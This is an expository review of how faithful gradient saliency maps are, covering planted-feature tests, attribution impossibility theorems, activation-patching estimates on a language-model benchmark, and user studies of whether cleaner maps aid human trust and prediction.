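Rearranging the pixels of every gradient map in the same arbitrary order makes the maps useless, but it doesn't change the rank correlation between a trained network's map and a random network's map. By that measure, the rearranged maps do as well as the originals on the weight randomization test. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

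A removal test would probably detect the rearranged maps. A good score on this test shows that the highlighted regions contain information about the class that is hard to replace, at least with the chosen method of filling in the removed pixels. If the test retrains the network, a good score doesn't show that the original network used that information.

Low infidelity comes closest to what people usually mean by faithfulness, because infidelity measures how well the map predicts the network's responses to changes in its input. A low score applies only to the changes used to compute it, so researchers should choose changes that match their question about the network, and do so before looking at the maps. If the changes are Gaussian noise with SmoothGrad's own σ, the exact average has the lowest possible infidelity by construction, so the size of the remaining error is more informative than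 the ranking. In the two-pixel network, even the best map for changes of 0.1 leaves about half of the squared change in the output unexplained.

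## Tests where the right answer is planted or measured

In removal tests, researchers have to infer which pixels matter. They can avoid much of this guesswork by building images in which they know which pixels carry information, or by studying parts of a network whose effects they can measure. When the features are planted, adversarially trained networks give much better maps than ordinary networks, and SmoothGrad does not make the ordinary networks' maps as good. When the effects are measured, averaging gradients helps a lot, but the benefit is limited.

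### A digit in half of the image

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

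Ordinary and adversarially trained networks all reached 99.99 per cent test accuracy, and blanking the whole pattern block changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradient maps should therefore highlight only the digit. The adversarially trained networks' maps did, but the ordinary networks' maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern. The result was the same for 2 against 4, for 3 against 7, and for all ten digits.

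Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. These networks had learned to use only the top block, and when the digit was moved to the bottom, their accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, barely above chance.

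They also considered whether the poor maps were left over from the random starting weights. On four image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them, so a simple leftover is unlikely. The subtler effect in the example of data on a line is still possible, because multiplication by the trained upper layers could also destroy the correlation.

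SmoothGrad leaked on the ordinary networks at all three noise levels tested (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). So did integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes. On the adversarially trained networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation still leaked.

Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so its result independently suggests that the ordinary networks' scores respond to the pattern block, though rarely enough to change the class. If so, the ordinary maps may be accurate even though the block is uninformative, as with the random patch in Kim and colleagues' images. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient reflects what would happen if the pattern changed, for instance to look more like a digit, but they warn that someone reading the map could easily conclude that the pattern itself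 was important to the prediction.

### Leakage in ten numbers

A simplified dataset shows how leakage can arise. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other nine are zero.

Shah and colleagues analyze very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on data like these. If training converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which keeps the training examples as far from the decision boundary as its limited weights allow. They prove that at least one such classifier has a loss gradient of equal size at all five informative positions, whichever one holds the signal, and zero at the other five. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way in practice.

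The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ has the same property. For an input whose first five numbers are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The gradient is correct, since raising any of the five numbers would raise the score, but it doesn't show which number produced the score for this input. SmoothGrad can't help, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

Robustness can help the gradient pick out the position with the signal. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35, the limit in the paper's experiment. Lowering all five informative numbers by 0.35 takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the class. A network can resist this attack by ignoring small values and counting only the amount by which each number exceeds 0.35 in size. After the same attack, the third position still contributes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the others contribute nothing,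 so the class stays correct. On the original input, this function's gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The adversarially trained networks' gradients also picked out the one position with the signal.

Applying SmoothGrad to such a network could bring back some of the leakage. With σ = 0.5, noise pushes an empty position past the threshold 48 per cent of the time, so the smoothed gradient would be about 0.48 at each empty position and 0.91 at the third position. Shah and colleagues did not see this on their robust BlockMNIST networks, where SmoothGrad's maps still highlighted only the digit.

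### The same comparison on photographs

Shah and colleagues adapted removal with retraining for ordinary photographs. In their test, DiffROAR, they keep the k per cent of pixels with the largest absolute gradients, blank the rest and train a new network on the result. They then train a second network in the same way, keeping the k per cent with the smallest absolute gradients. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average.

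For small fully connected networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers and no better than random on pictures of clothing. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below about 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the attack limit used in training.

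The results were similar for other architectures. With a fifth of the pixels kept, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 each after adversarial training with a limit of 6/255. Without retraining, the pattern varied between architectures and datasets.

DiffROAR has the weaknesses of other retraining tests, but its result is more convincing because it matches the one from BlockMNIST. The two results are probably the best evidence that training for robustness moves the gradient onto informative features, rather than just making the map look tidier.

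### Planted shortcuts

People often compute saliency maps to find out whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* planted a shortcut in the backgrounds of the training images, and the attribution methods it tested could reveal it. In a 2022 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues found the methods ineffective for users who don't know in advance what the shortcut is, especially when it is hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps could also indicate that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not. Feature leakage would produce such false alarms.

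### A theorem about attributions that add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, for networks in general, some attribution methods can't reliably show whether raising one feature would raise the output.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to the network's output at x minus its average output on one or more reference inputs, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network.

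Suppose someone who sees only the attribution tries to tell which of any two ways the network's output responds to a feature near x, such as rising or falling. Whatever rule they use, its worst-case chance of being right among the rising networks and its worst-case chance among the falling ones add up to at most 1, the total that tossing a coin gives.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the reference input be 0. One network computes f(t) = t. Another rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1.1 at t = 0.9, then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at t = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the reference, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both networks. The plain gradients at x, 1 and −1, do distinguish the networks, because raising the feature slightly raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

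The general proof does the same thing with more features. It keeps the network's behaviour near x fixed and changes the function between x and the reference input to give the attribution any desired value. This requires reference inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of networks flexible enough to allow such changes, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size.

The theorem covers integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path to a distant reference input. It doesn't cover SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around x, because SmoothGrad isn't complete. SmoothGrad can still give the wrong sign. For the network that rises and then falls, it gives −0.65 with σ = 0.1, which has the right sign. With σ = 1 it gives about 0.02, which has the wrong sign, because many of the noisy copies land on the rising part.

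The theorem concerns the worst case, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem is more common. They prove that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a random value of a and suitable reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also tested trained networks.

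For that experiment, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They measured the right answer by changing one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output varied unusually widely, as it would if the network relied on a watermark.

Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing, but in many other cases they failed too. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data are simpler, so a local slope is more informative. Another possible reason for the difference is that changing one pixel hardly affects the output. When they made smaller changes,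 the output sometimes stayed the same to within numerical precision.

The plain gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. How small they must be depends on the network, because a ReLU network can have a kink arbitrarily close to x. Querying the network many times also works if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. With such a limit, the paper estimates that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

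### Swapping activations inside a language model

Language models allow a more direct check. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Its components include attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. A component's activation is the list of numbers it outputs.

To measure a component's effect, researchers run the model on a base prompt and on a similar source prompt with a different answer. They then repeat the base run with that component's activation replaced by its value from the source run. The component's effect is how much this swap lowers the outcome, which is usually the logit difference (the base answer's logit minus the source answer's).

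Each swap needs its own run of the model. A gradient can estimate all the effects at once. If h is the activation and ℓ the logit difference, the estimate is

(h_base − h_source) · ∂ℓ/∂h,

with the gradient taken in the base run. This is the familiar straight-line approximation, applied to an internal component in place of a pixel. Researchers call it input times gradient or attribution patching.

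Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words. The first word gets the share w = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the difference between the two words' attention scores, and the logit difference is ℓ = 4w. If a is 0.5 in the base run and −0.5 in the source run, swapping in the source value lowers w from 0.62 to 0.38 and ℓ by 0.98. The gradient of ℓ with respect to a in the base run is 4w(1 − w) = 0.94. Since a falls by 1, the estimated drop in ℓ is also 0.94, close to the actual 0.98.

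Now let a be 6 in the base run and −2 in the source run. The share falls from 0.998 to 0.12, and the swap lowers ℓ by 3.51. But the softmax is saturated in the base run, meaning that the first word already has nearly all the attention and a small change in a hardly affects its share. The gradient is only 0.0099, so the estimated drop in ℓ is 8 × 0.0099, or about 0.08, which makes an important component look irrelevant.

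| Way of estimating the effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Actual swap | 3.51 |
| Gradient in the base run | 0.08 |
| Average over noise around a = 6, standard deviation 1 | 0.13 |
| Gradient with a softmax temperature of 2 | 0.72 |
| Average at 10 points between the two runs | 3.33 |
| Average at 30 points between the two runs | 3.46 |

Averaging gradients over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, barely helps because nearly all the noisy values stay in the flat region. Averaging them along the path from the source value to the base value works because the path crosses the steep region in between. In this example, the path average approaches the exact effect as more points are added. In a real model, it usually doesn't approach the exact effect, because the standard method blends the two prompts, which changes all the components together.

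### Changing the backward pass

One can also change how the gradient passes through certain operations, instead of averaging, without changing the model's outputs. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method Edin and colleagues use in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), makes three such changes.

The first divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax for the backward pass. This spreads the attention more evenly and makes the softmax less flat. In the example above, it raises the estimate from 0.08 to 0.72, still only a fifth of the true effect. The idea resembles the defence by Dombrowski and colleagues, who replaced ReLUs with smoother units only when computing the map.

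GIM also changes how gradients pass through layer normalization, which divides a list of numbers by their overall spread. Shrinking one component's contribution can also shrink the spread, which amplifies the remaining contributions and can hide the component's importance. GIM treats the spread as a constant, so the gradient excludes this compensation.

Finally, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Suppose the output is u·v, with both u and v equal to 2 in the base run and 0 in the source run. The ordinary estimate gives each an effect of 4, for a total of 8, although swapping both lowers the output by only 4. Halving gives each an effect of 2, which makes the total correct. But swapping u alone also lowers the output by 4, so the halved estimate is wrong for a single swap. Halving therefore makes more sense for dividing up the effect of a group of components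 than for predicting the effect of one.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests groups of components. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which person a sentence refers to. Each attribution method ranks the components. The benchmark leaves the highest-ranked ones as they were in the base run, sets the rest to their source values, and measures the share of the logit difference that remains. Its main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this share against the fraction of components kept, from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

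A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1, because some components work against the base answer and swapping them out can raise the logit difference above the full model's.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on the benchmark and added a second score, compactness. Compactness measures how often the model still prefers the base answer to the source answer, and gives more weight to small groups of components than CPR does. The table shows validation scores for rankings of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, averaged over 12 combinations of model and task.

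| Ranking method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Path average, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Path average, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Path average, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Measured effect of swapping each component alone | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The smoothest estimates are not the best ones. Averaging ten gradients along the path instead of one nearly triples the CPR, but averaging thirty doesn't raise it further. GIM matches the path averages on CPR with a single backward pass per example. Once an estimate gets past the flat regions, more averaging doesn't seem to fix the remaining errors.

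Rankings based on actual swaps score lower than the better gradient estimates. Each swap measures the true effect of one component, but the benchmark swaps many components together, and their joint effect can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. A path average also moves all the components at once, which may give it an advantage on this test.

Matryoshka attribution learns the ranking by training a score for each component, starting at zero. Each training step picks a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It blends each component's activation with its source value according to the weight, then uses the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model keeps its base answer. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are approximately a centred form of integrated gradients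 that gives more weight to the middle of the path.

The improvement comes from the later steps. With learning switched off, the method scored 1.33, about the same as the path averages, and with ten times as many training steps it scored 2.30. The method computes each new gradient while other components are already partly swapped out, so the ranking can reflect their interactions.

Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method, which is neither complete nor linear. It isn't complete because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores have no fixed total. They add that the method follows the practical advice given with the theorem, to define a task and optimize for it directly. Being outside the theorem's scope doesn't guarantee good answers, but here the benchmark can be used to check them.

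The method's lead is largest when it ranks the connections between components. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, it scored 5.6 when the paper appeared in September 2026, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The method trains on random group sizes to keep the logit difference high, which is close to what CPR rewards, so its higher score doesn't make it three times as accurate. For connections on the validation data, its compactness was 0.83, while path averages reached about 0.94. A version that trains more on small groups did better on compactness but somewhat worse on CPR.

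### Components that gradients rank wrongly

Averages over a whole ranking can hide consistent mistakes about particular components. On MIB, the weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on MLP blocks and much less on attention heads.

Donald Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, looked for such mistakes in small transformers with four layers and 20 components. The models learned to reverse or sort lists of up to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on longer lists. Ye measured a component's importance by the drop in accuracy after replacing its output with its average. Ye compared this with the size of the loss gradient for the component's weights, so the study doesn't directly test the activation estimates above.

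The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, with a correlation of −0.18 for one of the ten sorting networks. In sorting networks, gradients overestimated the importance of attention heads in the second layer and underestimated the importance of those in the last. Second-layer gradients were about 3.3 times as large as last-layer gradients, so some of the error may come from comparing raw sizes across layers.

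Ye's explanation is that the overrated components compensate for each other when one is removed. On sorting, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what would be predicted from the individual results. Ye gets that figure by dividing the joint loss by the average loss for one component, but the natural prediction is the sum of the individual losses. The sorting networks had about 3.5 overrated heads each, so if the joint test removed all of them, the sum would be about 11 points and the joint loss about 4 times that.

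The joint loss is still large, which makes the label "overrated" doubtful. In another test on sorting, removing the two most overrated components caused an average loss of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated, though the results varied widely between networks. On reversal, removing the overrated pair caused the smaller loss, 10.1 points compared with 36.4. For the sorting networks, the gradients may have been partly right about components that looked dispensable only because Ye removed them one at a time.

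## What human studies show about cleaner maps

Human studies of saliency maps measure whether people like a map, whether it makes them trust the network more, and whether it helps them predict the network's outputs or catch its mistakes. A doctor might find a map clear and trust the classifier more because of it, yet miss just as many of its errors. People tend to like cleaner maps and to trust the network more when they see them. The evidence on whether cleaner maps help people predict outputs or catch mistakes is mixed, and most of it concerns SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, not networks trained to be smoother.

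### Ratings of clarity and trust

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from their three kinds of network. They used ten images from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, so each student rated 60 maps. The maps appeared in random order, and students didn't know which network each came from. Students scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision (sufficiency) and whether it made them trust the classification. Finally, they saw the three networks' maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

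| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, with smoothing block | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students often described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained ones as sharper but incomplete. The improvement over the ordinary network was large, but even the best maps scored only slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3, and the smoothing block raised the trust rating by only 0.06. The paper's extremely small p-values probably overstate the certainty, because its tests seem to treat the ratings as independent even though each student gave many of them.

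The study measured liking and trust but not understanding. A student could rate a map as sufficient without being able to predict what the network would do with the next image. The study also didn't test whether the trust was deserved. The adversarially trained networks received trust ratings about one point higher than the ordinary ones, although they were about 10 percentage points less accurate on clean images from both datasets. The students were judging individual classifications, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but it shows that people can place more trust in a less accurate network.

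### Judging altered digits

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study to test whether a gradient-penalized network's mistakes make sense to people. They showed 11 participants attacked images of digits and asked for the two labels a reasonable classifier would be most likely to choose. They counted a network's mistake as reasonable if a participant found the attacker's target digit plausible or found the image unrecognizable. The study didn't involve saliency maps.

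By this measure, 41.8 per cent of the penalized network's mistakes on handwritten digits were reasonable, compared with 26.0 per cent for an ordinary network. On house numbers, the figures were 81.5 and 63.3 per cent. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each percentage is based on only about 55 judgments, because 11 people judged 30 images each, spread over three networks and two datasets. The measure is also generous because it counts mistakes on unrecognizable images as reasonable, even when the attack made the digit unrecognizable.

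### Predicting what the network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding more directly, with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's output on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the answer without helping participants understand the network.

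The three tasks used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. One group saw maps of generally eye-catching regions, computed without the network.

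| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Eye-catching regions | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that did significantly better than no maps on both of the first two tasks, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful method they tested. Its advantage over the plain gradient is less certain. The two methods tied on the leaves task. On huskies and wolves, the SmoothGrad group got 68.7 per cent correct in the first round, against 53.9 for the plain gradient group, but by the third round the figures were 78.0 and 73.3. Each group gave only about 210 answers per round, so the third-round gap could easily be due to chance. Smoothing may mainly have helped people learn the pattern faster.

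No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features in those parts matter. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the reader still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which prediction. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. If this explanation is right, smoothing can't solve the problem, because a smoother map still shows only locations.

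The maps that scored best on the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance, did not help people the most. If anything, maps with better scores had a slight tendency to help less.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most groups also saw one of four visual aids:

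- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class a high score
- a map of the most noticeable object, made by a separate network
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

The classifier was right on a third of the selected images and wrong on another third, and the rest were adversarial examples that fooled it. The table shows the percentage of people's judgments that were correct.

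| Shown besides the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the map of the most noticeable object worked about as well as the attribution maps, although it contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse when they saw an extremal perturbation map or similar training images than when they saw only the confidence score. On adversarial dog photos, people did best with the confidence score alone, and adding a heat map or similar training images tended to make them accept the wrong label.

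The maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People with heat maps were then 6 to 8 points more accurate than the classifier's confidence threshold, though the confidence score alone accounted for 4 of those points. On ordinary dog photos, people with heat maps did worse than the threshold, probably because few knew the breeds.

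### Sixty-eight studies together

The pattern is similar across a much larger set of experiments. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, including 47 that compared seeing a map with seeing no explanation. Maps helped in 26 of these, had no effect in 33 and did harm in 14. The counts overlap because one study can find different effects in different conditions, and they don't show how large the effects were.

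How much the maps helped depended heavily on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the network, such as reliance on the background. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, and in one study they led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

Map quality had surprisingly little effect on performance. In several studies, people performed about as well with maps that highlighted irrelevant areas as with sensible ones. In a study of radiologists diagnosing fractures, finely detailed maps led to higher accuracy than coarse ones, but only in one group of participants, which is slight evidence against heavy blurring. Most of the reviewed studies used Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, so they provide limited evidence about removing speckle from input gradients.

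### Why an expected map is persuasive

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by assuming the network will classify an image as they would. They then compare its map with the one they would draw themselves to justify each possible label. In the theory, the probability a person gives to a label is proportional to

(probability before seeing the map) · e^(−λ(1 − s)),

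where s is the similarity between the map shown and the map the person would draw for that label, from 0 to 1. The number λ sets how strongly similarity counts.

Suppose a photo shows a cat on a cushion, and someone thinks there is a 73 per cent chance that the network labels it "cat" and a 27 per cent chance that it labels it "cushion". With λ = 3, a map that highlights the cat, with similarities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "cushion", raises the probability of "cat" to 94 per cent. A map that highlights the cushion, with the similarities reversed, lowers it to 31 per cent. A speckled map that is equally similar to both leaves it at 73 per cent.

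To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had misclassified. Without maps, people expected the correct label 73 per cent of the time. Maps improved their predictions of the network's label by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. The theory's predictions for individual images correlated with people's actual accuracy at 0.86. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports an experiment with 631 participants in which maps also helped when the network was wrong and hurt when it was right.

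A map can expose a mistake if it highlights something unexpected, but many mistakes produce no such clue. When a network confuses two dog breeds, for example, people would expect the map to highlight the dog's head for either label. Suppose the network is right on 80 per cent of dog photos, and its map highlights the head in 95 per cent of the photos it gets right and 90 per cent of the photos it gets wrong. Seeing the head highlighted should raise the probability that the label is right only from 80 to 81 per cent. Anyone who takes the map as strong evidence will trust the network too much. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the classifier was right.

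Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, found that more interpretable maps can increase trust. Their 209 participants worked with an AI that screened photographs for obesity or drowsiness. In the harder task, detecting drowsiness, showing a map lowered trust, but trust was higher when the maps were easier to interpret. The analysis included the AI's accuracy as a separate factor, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the higher trust.

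Greater trust can come with worse decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of a similar problem, confirmation bias, among researchers who judge attribution methods by eye.

### An exact map that nobody can read

People usually defend cleaner maps by arguing that an illegible map helps nobody, however exact it is. As an extreme case, Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's weights is a completely faithful explanation, but no one could use it to predict what the network will do. Nguyen and colleagues planned to test plain gradients and integrated gradients, but dropped both after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

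This argument is right that people need to be able to read a map, but speckle doesn't always prevent that. In the leaf task, plain gradients helped people as much as SmoothGrad did. A map can also be easy to read and still not help, as the maps of eye-catching regions showed.

The map that is easiest to read may be the least informative about the network. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, had 62 people label faces as happy or angry while seeing only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest. With 6 to 15 per cent of the pixels visible, people were almost twice as certain with Guided Backpropagation as with the plain gradient, measured by how often they answered "I don't know". But Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones, so the method may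 have helped people recognize faces by preserving outlines, whatever the network has learned.

None of these performance experiments compared an ordinary network with one trained to be smoother. Such a comparison would need a group without maps for each network to show whether the cleaner maps helped, because people may find a smoother network easier to predict anyway. There is a hint of this in the pilot study by Ross and Doshi-Velez, where people found the penalized network's mistakes somewhat more reasonable even without seeing any maps.
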